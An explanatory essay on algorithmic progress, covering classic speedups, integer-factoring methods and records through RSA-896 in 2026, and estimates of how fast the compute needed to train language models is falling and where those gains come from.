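Shamos's step from n² to n log n reduced the computation by a factor of 100 for an input of a thousand days and 50,000 for a million. All the improvements together reduced it by a factor of a million at the smaller size and a trillion at the larger. Averaged over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, that is 39% a year at the smaller size and 93% at the larger, even though nothing improved after 1982.

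The larger figure, a trillionfold gain, needs some caution because it compares Kadane's method with a calculation that nobody would have run. At a billion operations a second, the obvious method would take about 32 years on a million days of data. The speed-ups for problems that old solvers could not finish have much the same limitation.

Sherry and Thompson conclude that algorithms have probably mattered most in fields with very large data sets, including machine learning. That may be right for tasks such as searching a database for the closest match, where the gain rises from a factor of 15 for a hundred items to a factor of about four million for a hundred million. The survey is weaker evidence about training neural networks because it covers only exact algorithms.

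### Better growth rates that save no time

Growth rates leave out the constant multiplier. A method that takes 1,000n operations has a better growth rate than one that takes n², but it is slower whenever n is below 1,000. If new algorithms usually had larger constants, the survey would exaggerate progress. Sherry and Thompson counted the operations, constants included, for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families and found nearly the same gains as when they left the constants out.

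Matrix multiplication is an important exception. The ordinary method of multiplying two tables of numbers with N rows and N columns takes about N³ operations. An algorithm that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published in 1990 has a growth rate of about N^2.376. The growth rates alone suggest that it needs about 300 times fewer operations for tables with 10,000 rows, but Sherry and Thompson knew of no program that used it or its successors, because these algorithms have huge constant factors. If the constant factor were a million, the algorithm would save operations only on tables with more than four billion rows.

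When the existing method already takes close to n operations, a modest increase in the constant factor can cancel the gain from a better growth rate. The fast Fourier transform, the standard method for splitting a signal into its frequencies, takes on the order of n log₂ n operations. Reducing this to n√(log₂ n) saves a factor of only 4.5 for a million samples and 5.5 for a billion. If the new method's constant is six times as large, it is slower at both sizes and becomes faster only above about 70 billion samples. Operation counts also leave out the time spent moving data in and out of memory, which programmers have spent decades reducing for the standard method.

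### The quadratic sieve and the number field sieve

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. RSA encryption depends on this being hard for the product of two large primes. In 1991 the company RSA published a list of such products as a challenge, and researchers have used them to test factoring methods ever since.

The quadratic sieve looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number. Take 1,817. Squaring the numbers just above its square root and subtracting 1,817 gives

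43² − 1,817 = 32 = 2⁵

47² − 1,817 = 392 = 2³ × 7²

Neither 32 nor 392 is a square, but their product is 112², so (43 × 47)² − 112² is a multiple of 1,817. This difference equals (2,021 − 112) × (2,021 + 112), or 1,909 × 2,133. The largest number that divides both 1,909 and 1,817 is 23, which gives the factorization 1,817 = 23 × 79.

For a large number, the slow part is finding enough results like 32 and 392 that split entirely into small primes. Sieving speeds this up. The result for 44 is 119, which is divisible by 7, so the results for 51, 58 and every seventh number after that are also divisible by 7, and the program doesn't have to test each one. A matrix calculation then finds which results to multiply together to make a square.

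With larger numbers, the results get larger too and rarely split into small primes. The number field sieve, which mathematicians developed around 1990, replaces each of them with two smaller numbers. Both have to split into small primes, but for large enough problems this is more likely than one very large number doing so. The approximate numbers of operations needed to factor N are

quadratic sieve: e^√(ln N × ln ln N)

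number field sieve: e^(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

These formulas ignore smaller terms, so they are only a rough guide. Under them, the newer method, the number field sieve, needs about three times as many operations as the quadratic sieve for a 100-digit number. The two are nearly equal at 130 digits. The quadratic sieve needs about four times as many operations as the number field sieve at 155 digits, and about 270 times as many at 250 digits.

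### Factoring records from 1990 to 2020

The names of the challenge numbers are confusing. As *New RSA number factored* explains, some give the length in decimal digits and others in binary digits, or bits, so RSA-768 is smaller than RSA-260. Here are some of the records in decimal digits:

| Year | Digits | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 116 | Quadratic sieve |
| 1993 | 120 | Quadratic sieve |
| 1994 | 129 | Quadratic sieve |
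| 1996 | 130 | Number field sieve |
| 1999 | 155 | Number field sieve |
| 2009 | 232 (RSA-768) | Number field sieve |
| 2020 | 250 | Number field sieve |
| September 2026 | 260 | Number field sieve |
| September 2026 | 270 (RSA-896) | Number field sieve |

The clearest algorithmic gain came from the change of method in 1996. Factoring the 130-digit record number that year took only a fraction of the computer time needed for the 129-digit one two years earlier.

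Most of the other records also used more compute. *General Purpose Factoring Records*, a copy of a table that Grace used, lists 275 MIPS-years for the 1990 record and 830 for the 1993 record. A MIPS-year is the work done in a year by a computer that runs a million instructions per second. Grace found that the computer time used for the records had risen about ten-thousand-fold since 1990, but did not determine how much of the progress came from hardware.

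The quadratic sieve formula implies that factoring a 232-digit number takes roughly 200 million times as many operations as factoring a 116-digit one. If researchers used 10,000 times as much compute, better methods and better programs saved the other factor of 20,000. Algorithms would then account for slightly over half of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Either factor could easily be off by ten times or more, because the formula is approximate and the units of computer time changed. Compute grew because teams used faster machines, and also because they used more of them for longer.

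Recent runs of the old method help show what hardware alone can do. *cuda-mpqs*, a version of the quadratic sieve for GPUs, factors a 100-digit challenge number in 219 seconds on an older Nvidia TITAN RTX and in 51 seconds on an H100. In July 2026 it also factored the 155-digit number. According to *Integer factorization records*, the 1999 team needed a large group of contributors, the better algorithm and nine days on a Cray supercomputer to do that. New machines can therefore make up for an old method at 155 digits, where the formulas imply that it needs about four times as much computation as the better algorithm. At 250 digits, the old method would need far more computation than the better one.

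Grace described the growth of the records as fairly consistent, at 5.5 digits a year over two decades. Growth slowed soon afterwards, with the record rising by 18 digits between 2009 and 2020, or less than two a year. The record then did not change for more than six years.

### RSA-260 and RSA-896

The 2020 record is a good baseline for the two that followed. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the factorization took roughly 2,700 core-years, or 2,700 years of work for one core of a 2.1-gigahertz Intel processor. Sieving took 2,450 core-years and the matrix calculation took 250. The team used CADO-NFS, a free program for the number field sieve.

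Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. According to *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo's Slovak-language summary of Lu's technical account, Lu used the same algorithm and a heavily optimised version of the same program. The main change was to move the heaviest calculations to GPUs. Cognition's Devin AI coding agents helped write and optimise the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the runs.

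The run took about 4,900 GPU-days, at an estimated cost of $414,000. Choosing the polynomial that defines the search took 643 GPU-days, sieving took 3,813, and the matrix calculation took 467. Many GPUs ran in parallel, so the main computation took only about two weeks.

Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the 2020 record, said that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250 (Hall, 2026, *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*). At that rate, the old program would have needed about 7,350 core-years for sieving. Lu used 10.4 GPU-years, so each GPU did the work of about 700 processor cores. But a data-centre GPU is far larger and more expensive than a core, and this ratio doesn't show whether the new program performs fewer operations.

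Lu estimates that the practical cost of sieving fell about tenfold compared with the best publicly known work. The savings came from better code and from hardware that does more arithmetic per dollar, not from a better growth rate. The published figures don't separate the effects of code and hardware, a difficulty that also arose with linear programming on GPUs.

Sixteen days after RSA-260 was factored, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with Claude, the company's AI model (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). The work ran on GPUs that were otherwise idle (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on them, and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running continuously for ten days.

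The number field sieve formula predicts that RSA-896 would take about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260. It took 2.2 times as many GPU-years. The GPUs may have differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign of a large saving beyond Lu's. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA, also describes the 2026 results as faster engineering with no new mathematics.

The AI systems mainly contributed skilled programming to the factoring records, much as a language model did when it wrote specialised SAT solvers from published methods. A field can go for years without anyone adapting its best algorithm to the best available hardware, and cheaper programming makes it more likely that someone will.

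Such savings add few digits because the difficulty of factoring grows quickly with the size of the number. At the current record size, a tenfold saving in computation is enough for about 24 more digits. RSA-2048, a commonly used key size, has 617 digits, and *Is RSA broken?* estimates that it is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896. After ten more tenfold savings, factoring it would still take three and a half times as much computation as RSA-896 did.

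## How fast the compute needed to train AI models has fallen

AI researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing the training compute needed to reach a chosen level of performance in different years. For language models, the main estimates of the yearly fall in compute range from about threefold to sixtyfold.

### Image recognition and early language models

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. The newer networks saved compute by needing fewer passes through the training pictures, less computation per pass, or both. These are some of the networks that set a record for cheapness, with savings relative to AlexNet:

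| Network | Saving in passes | Saving per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

A saving of 0.38 means that GoogLeNet needed about 2.6 times as much computation per pass as AlexNet.

Small choices affected the result a good deal. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 passes through the training data and took another 28 to reach 79.1%. If its developers had stopped at 62, the total saving would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The saving also varied by task. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold saving in three years, or nearly fourfold a year.

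The chosen level of performance can matter even more. An old network can reach a low level with somewhat more compute, so new designs seem to have saved little. But it might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a high level, and then nearly all the progress is attributed to algorithms. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that this choice can change the estimated pace about tenfold.

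Some studies estimate the fall in compute by fitting a single equation to models at many levels of performance. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for ImageNet in 2022 and estimated that the compute needed halved every nine months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which people usually round to threefold.

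At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 22,000-fold over nine years. Ho and colleagues never observed a drop that large between any two models in their data, and they warn against extrapolating the trend over long periods.

### Two ways to fit a trend

The simpler method is to fit a line through the models that needed the least training compute to reach a given level of capability. Suppose the first model to reach some test score used 10²⁴ FLOP at the start of 2023, a second used 2 × 10²³ a year later, and a third used 10²² a year after that. The base-10 logarithms are 24, 23.3 and 22. The best-fitting line through them falls by 1 a year, so the compute needed fell tenfold a year.

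With so few points, one wrong compute estimate can noticeably change the slope, and outsiders often have to estimate training compute because developers don't publish it. If the last model really used 4 × 10²² FLOP, the line falls by only 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or fivefold. The method is also prone to underestimates, because a model whose compute has been underestimated is more likely to look like the one that used the least.

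The other method is to fit a statistical model of how capability depends on compute and time. Ho and colleagues started from a known relationship for language models:

loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. N is the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts, and D is the amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants to estimate from the data. To represent better algorithms, Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow at a constant rate each year. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two savings multiply. For example, if better algorithms doubled the effective number of parameters every 24 months and the effective amount of text every 12 months, the compute needed would halve every 8 months.

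*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a simpler equation for its main estimate. It combines 38 tests into one capability scale, on which the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and assumes that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the software. The first step is to estimate k from models that differ in size but share the same training method. Three generations of Meta's Llama models give an average of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 points. The second step is to see how fast b rises among the most capable models. It rose by 0.297 points a year, as much as 0.77 of a tenfold increase in compute would add, and 10^0.77 is about 6. The estimate is therefore a sixfold fall each year.

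The uncertainty comes mostly from k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models alone gives 0.20, which implies that the compute needed falls fourfold a year. The Llama 3.1 models give 0.12, which implies a twentyfold fall. A lower k means that extra compute adds less capability, so software has to explain more of the improvement. Each of these estimates is based on only four models.

### The newer estimates

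The highest figures come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of several capability levels, Scher fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with the least training compute. The median line showed the compute needed falling 16-fold a year. A weighted average of the slopes, with weights Scher chose by judgement, gave almost 60-fold.

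The median is the better guide, because a few very steep lines distort the average. At one capability level, the line fell 30,000-fold a year. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, explains in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI that a line is too steep when it starts from an unusually wasteful model. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If compute kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

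*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also uses this method as a check. The lines give estimates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. A simple regression on all the models gives twentyfold, but compute and software improved together, so a regression cannot easily separate their effects.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures an AI model's capability by what the evaluation group METR calls its time horizon, the length of the software tasks it can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Within two families of models that shared a training method, ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. At that rate, a 3.3-fold increase would take about 14 times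 the compute. If training compute grew fourfold a year, better software must have supplied the remaining factor of about 3.4. The paper's estimate from the full data is 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separated the progress all developers shared from each company's own advantage. Between the first and last parts of that period, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5. The midpoints of those parts are about 20 months apart, so the compute needed fell roughly 3.5-fold a year. On a test of difficult mathematics, it fell by a factor of 11, or about 4.4-fold a year.

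In the February essay, Ho's best guess is that the compute needed to train AI models falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. This is higher than most formal estimates because Ho tries to include improvements that they leave out. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
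|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7-fold | |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, language | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 3.5-fold | |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho's judgement, February 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher's median line | 16-fold | |
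| Scher's weighted average | 60-fold | |

Most of the ranges are 95% intervals, but Ho's is an 80% range of personal belief. Scher also gives a 20-fold forecast for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

Informal guesses fall towards the lower end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed fourfold a year in 2025, and *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* settles on 6.3-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a similarly low estimate for prices, by Gundlach and colleagues, that better algorithms cut the price of running freely downloadable models 3.2-fold a year at a fixed score on hard science questions. But the price of running a model can fall without any change in the compute needed to train it.

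Papers from later in 2026 mostly reuse existing estimates. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) uses a threefold annual fall in the compute needed for training, with sixfold as a higher alternative. In August, Barnett still gave the range as threefold to sixtyfold.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher's numbers describe catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how much software improvements help developers reach capabilities that no model has yet. The two rates can differ widely, because a developer who is catching up knows the capability is achievable, can read about some of the methods, and can often learn from the leading model's answers.

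The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model took roughly a tenth of the compute to train and did better on tests. At that pace, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability would fall about 40-fold a year. But the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so it needs extra compute each time someone uses it, which offsets part of the reduction in training compute.

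Mertens and colleagues measured both kinds of progress on the same data. Among the main developers, the smallest amount of training compute used to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years, or six- to sevenfold a year. With small developers included, it fell 8,000-fold, or more than 60-fold a year. Which developers are included makes as much difference to the estimate as the gap between the middle and the top of the table.

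Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to the amount of compute. GPT-4.5, the best model in the last part of their data, used almost 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, the best in the first part, while the shared software gain was only 7.5-fold.

This comparison probably understates the role of software, because Llama 2 70B was not at the frontier. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was stronger and much larger. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in compute for the leading language models at fivefold a year, or about 14-fold over the roughly 20 months between the two periods. If compute grew 14-fold, a 7.5-fold software gain would be 43% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

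*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds a smaller difference. Its estimate is sixfold when based on the most capable models at each date, and ninefold (with a range of 3 to 40) when based on the models with the best software for their size.

### Distillation from larger models

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. According to Ho's essay, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of BERT, an earlier language model, with about 3% of the training compute. That is a more than thirtyfold reduction, counting only DistilBERT's own training run.

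The saving from distillation disappears if the count includes the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10²⁵ FLOP and uses it to teach a small one that takes 10²³. The small model seems a hundred times as efficient, but the company has used a total of 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A second company with access to the large model's answers does save nearly all of that compute. Distillation therefore belongs in a measure of how fast capabilities spread, but not in a measure of how little compute anyone could have used to reach the capability first, when there was no larger model to learn from.

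Synthetic data, which is training text written by an AI model, has a similar effect. It may explain the most extreme result in the study by Mertens and colleagues, who estimate that Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers. Microsoft is well known for training its Phi models on synthetic text.

Removing distilled models from the data makes little difference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an estimate of sixfold without them and fivefold with them. This is some evidence that distillation isn't the main cause of the high estimates, but it isn't strong, because companies seldom disclose whether they used distillation. Even leading models may have learned partly from larger ones, as OpenAI's o3 may have from GPT-4.5.

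### Post-training and tests

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text, such as rewarding it for correct solutions to mathematics problems. Ho and colleagues left it out in 2024 because they measured only how well models predict text. Their threefold figure therefore excludes the methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In the February essay, Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved efficiency about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests.

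Newer estimates include the benefits of post-training but usually not all the compute it used, because few companies publish that figure. If a model used 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and another 10²⁴ for post-training, a data set that lists only the pre-training compute makes the model look twice as efficient as it is. Post-training was a small part of the total for most models until recently, so this probably matters more for the latest ones. Counting the benefits of post-training but not its compute raises the measured rate of progress, while leaving out both, as the 2024 study did, lowers it.

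Developers can also tune a model to the tests that researchers use, which would make progress look faster than it is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checks for this by comparing capability scores from tests that AI companies advertise with scores from tests they don't. The advertised tests gave scores 0.12 points higher on average, a difference that could easily be chance. On the paper's scale, 0.12 points corresponds to about a twofold difference in compute. Even if the difference is real, tuning of that size can't explain rates of tenfold a year over several years. However, the check would miss any tuning that improves scores on both groups of tests.

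### Differences between laboratories

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a more basic objection to the 2024 study. The study's equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good software in a given year. In fact, some laboratories are better than others, and their skill may affect how much data and compute they choose to use.

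The error could be in either direction. If the most skilled laboratories also use the most data, the equation attributes the effect of their skill to data and underestimates software progress. In one of Whitfill's simulations of this case, the estimate was 16.5% a year when true progress was 45%. If skilled laboratories can beat their competitors with less data, the equation overestimates progress. In a simulation of that case, with the same true progress, the estimate was 93%.

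The 2024 figure may be too high. In experiments that keep the software fixed, the exponent β, which measures how much extra data helps, is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated it at about 0.04. Since the equation divides by β to get the rate of progress, Whitfill's first-pass correction makes progress nine times slower on a logarithmic scale. That would turn a 2.7-fold yearly fall in the compute needed into a fall of about 10%. Ho calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

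A correction that large seems unlikely, though. Whitfill notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data. Later studies also avoid the assumption. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the value of compute within families of models that share the same software and finds sixfold. Whitfill's work with Snodin and Becker does the same and finds 3.5-fold. Mertens and colleagues allow each major developer its own level of efficiency and still find about 3.5-fold. Their approach can't remove the problem entirely, because models from the same developer vary too. After allowing for release date, some of these models turned compute into test scores 41 times as efficiently as others.

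Most of this evidence fits a three- to tenfold yearly fall in the compute needed to train recent language models. The higher part of that range depends on how much post-training has added. All these figures are based on the assumption that a software gain is equally large at every scale of training, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* rejects.

### Growth in compute and cheaper chips

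Developers have increased training compute about as fast as they have improved software. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Most of the growth comes from spending, with the cost of training rising 3.5-fold a year. The rest comes from better chips, whose performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.2-fold a year, close to the growth in compute.

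Multiplying growth in training compute by software progress gives growth in effective compute. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the results depend heavily on which software estimate is right:

| Yearly software progress | Growth in effective compute | Share from software, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 30% |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 41% |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 53% |
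| 10-fold | 50-fold | 59% |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 71% |

*From AGI to ASI* makes a similar calculation with somewhat slower growth in compute and threefold software progress, and rounds the result down to tenfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives fivefold growth in compute and, citing a 2024 study, two- to sixfold software progress. Scher's 16-fold and 60-fold figures shouldn't be used in this calculation, because they describe how fast others catch up, and effective compute is meant to describe the leading models.

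Software is improving much faster than chips. The cost-effectiveness of chips grows 49% a year, so it takes almost three years to triple and nearly six to increase tenfold. If software progress were threefold in a year, it and cheaper chips would together cut the cost of reproducing a model that took $100 million to train to about $22 million after that year. With tenfold progress, the cost would fall to about $7 million.

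## Where the efficiency gains of language models come from

The yearly estimates measure how fast the compute needed for training has fallen, but they don't show which improvements reduced it. The fall could come from a steady stream of small inventions, from one or two large ones whose value grows with the size of the training run, or from better training text. Several researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart by training old and new designs side by side.

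### Removing improvements one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold saving in compute implied by Ho and colleagues' trend. They replaced one component at a time in a small modern language model, with 3.6 million parameters, with an older one. Each time, they retuned the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments during training, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

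| Modern component | What it replaced | Compute needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal values before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87 times |
| Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 times |
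| A newer schedule for lowering the learning rate | An older schedule | Less than 1.05 times |

None of these changes halves the compute needed on its own, and together they save less than the product of their separate gains. If the gains multiplied, reversing four of the changes at once (all but Adam) would have raised training compute 3.55-fold, but it rose only 1.33-fold. Including the switch from the previous type of network, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

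Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T. The parts of a modern network suit each other, so swapping one part does extra damage. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because 1.33 and 7.9 come from fitted curves. Individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9, still below the products.

### Why the Transformer's advantage grows with scale

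Before 2017, most language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, so it can't recover anything the summary leaves out. A Transformer keeps all the earlier tokens available and calculates how relevant each one is to the current position, a step called attention. During training, it can process all the tokens of a passage at once, which suits GPUs.

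Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted the results to

loss = 1.9 + A ÷ C^α

where C is training compute and A is a constant. The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

Ten times the compute cuts the Transformer's removable loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. The LSTM needs about 24 times the compute to match the 19% cut, so the Transformer's efficiency advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in its compute. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 26 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. Similarly, alpha-beta pruning in chess saves more work the deeper a program searches.

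The smaller improvements hardly changed the scaling exponent, which was 0.089 for a Transformer with 2017-style components and 0.093 with the improvements. Gundlach and colleagues considered these close enough to treat the efficiency gain as constant, but over seven orders of magnitude of compute, the difference would double the gain.

### Balancing model size and training text

The other large gain came from changing how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to train a larger model. Under their formula, a developer with a hundred times the compute would train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text.

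Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and training data should grow equally as compute increases, so a hundredfold increase in compute should go to a model ten times larger trained on ten times more text. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used the same compute but a quarter of the text.

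This gain also depends on scale. The formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* implies that switching to the Chinchilla balance saves almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.4 at 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 because it wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and because finding it took many expensive runs.

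### A total of about 3,360

When the estimates are extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla balance 3.7 and everything else 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of this on a logarithmic scale. Commentary from before November 2026 often quotes a total above 20,000, which comes from the first version of the paper. With the revised total, a factor of about 6.5 out of the 22,000 remains unexplained. Better ways of splitting text into tokens, better data and many small improvements could account for it.

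The total depends on a very long extrapolation. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs, and the largest runs used several orders of magnitude less compute than the leading models of 2023. Even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be 485 if the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller and 35,860 if it were 25% larger. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

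Some other gains may be underestimated. Most of the factor of 2.6 comes from mixture of experts, a design that divides a model into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test it and took a constant gain of 2 from earlier studies. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, cites two studies that found much larger gains, sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain grows with compute. A gain of 7 instead of 2 would raise the total to about 12,000.

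Two newer papers report further gains that grow with the scale of training. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) presents a replacement for Adam whose advantage reaches about 1.4-fold, although Gundlach and colleagues found that Adam's own advantage over plain gradient descent did not grow with scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) changes the Transformer and reports a 1.55-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The 3,360 figure covers nothing after 2023, so it excludes these methods and the training behind reasoning models.

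### The same models, improving by 63% or not at all

Scale-dependent gains create a paradox about the rate of progress. Suppose a developer trains the same design every year, a modern Transformer with mixture of experts, using 4.2 times as much compute as the year before. A dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, needs twice the compute to match each year's model, so efficiency measured against the dense Transformer doesn't improve.

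Gundlach and colleagues calculate that an LSTM's compute disadvantage grows by about 63% a year. If an LSTM needs 1,000 times the compute to match this year's model, it will need 1,630 times to match next year's and about 11,500 times to match the one five years from now. Efficiency measured against the LSTM therefore rises by about 63% a year, even if nobody invents a new algorithm.

A forecaster therefore can't assume that a rate measured against an old method will continue if training runs stop growing. Using the first version's larger figures, Forethought estimated that if every run from 2017 to 2025 had been held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Most of that smaller gain would have come from the original switch to Transformers.

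Two objections weaken the inference from this to the published trends. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that Ho and colleagues' data include models of different sizes from the same period, so their equation should separate the effect of compute from that of newer methods. It should show no progress if later models of the same size are no better. In practice, later models also tended to use more compute, which makes the separation unreliable. The second objection, raised in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is that researchers may have favoured methods suited to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. With fixed compute, they might have found better methods for small runs.

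### Better training text

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions resembling the tests. Millidge also points to spending on data, noting that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each earn about $1 billion a year.

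The Qwen3 comparison doesn't isolate data quality, because Qwen3 was also trained on more data. Millidge admits to having little detailed evidence and proposes training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same compute, as a direct test.

Patel and Han ran a test of this kind in *pretraining progress is mostly data* in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the text collections from OpenWebText (web pages that Reddit users had linked to) to UltraFineWeb (a filtered selection from a much wider scrape of the web). They trained all 49 combinations, along with other runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests.

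At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. If the compute savings were fully independent, they would multiply to about 44. But the newest recipe and text together improved on the 2019 recipe and text by only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The separate gains overstate the total, as they did in the experiments on single components.

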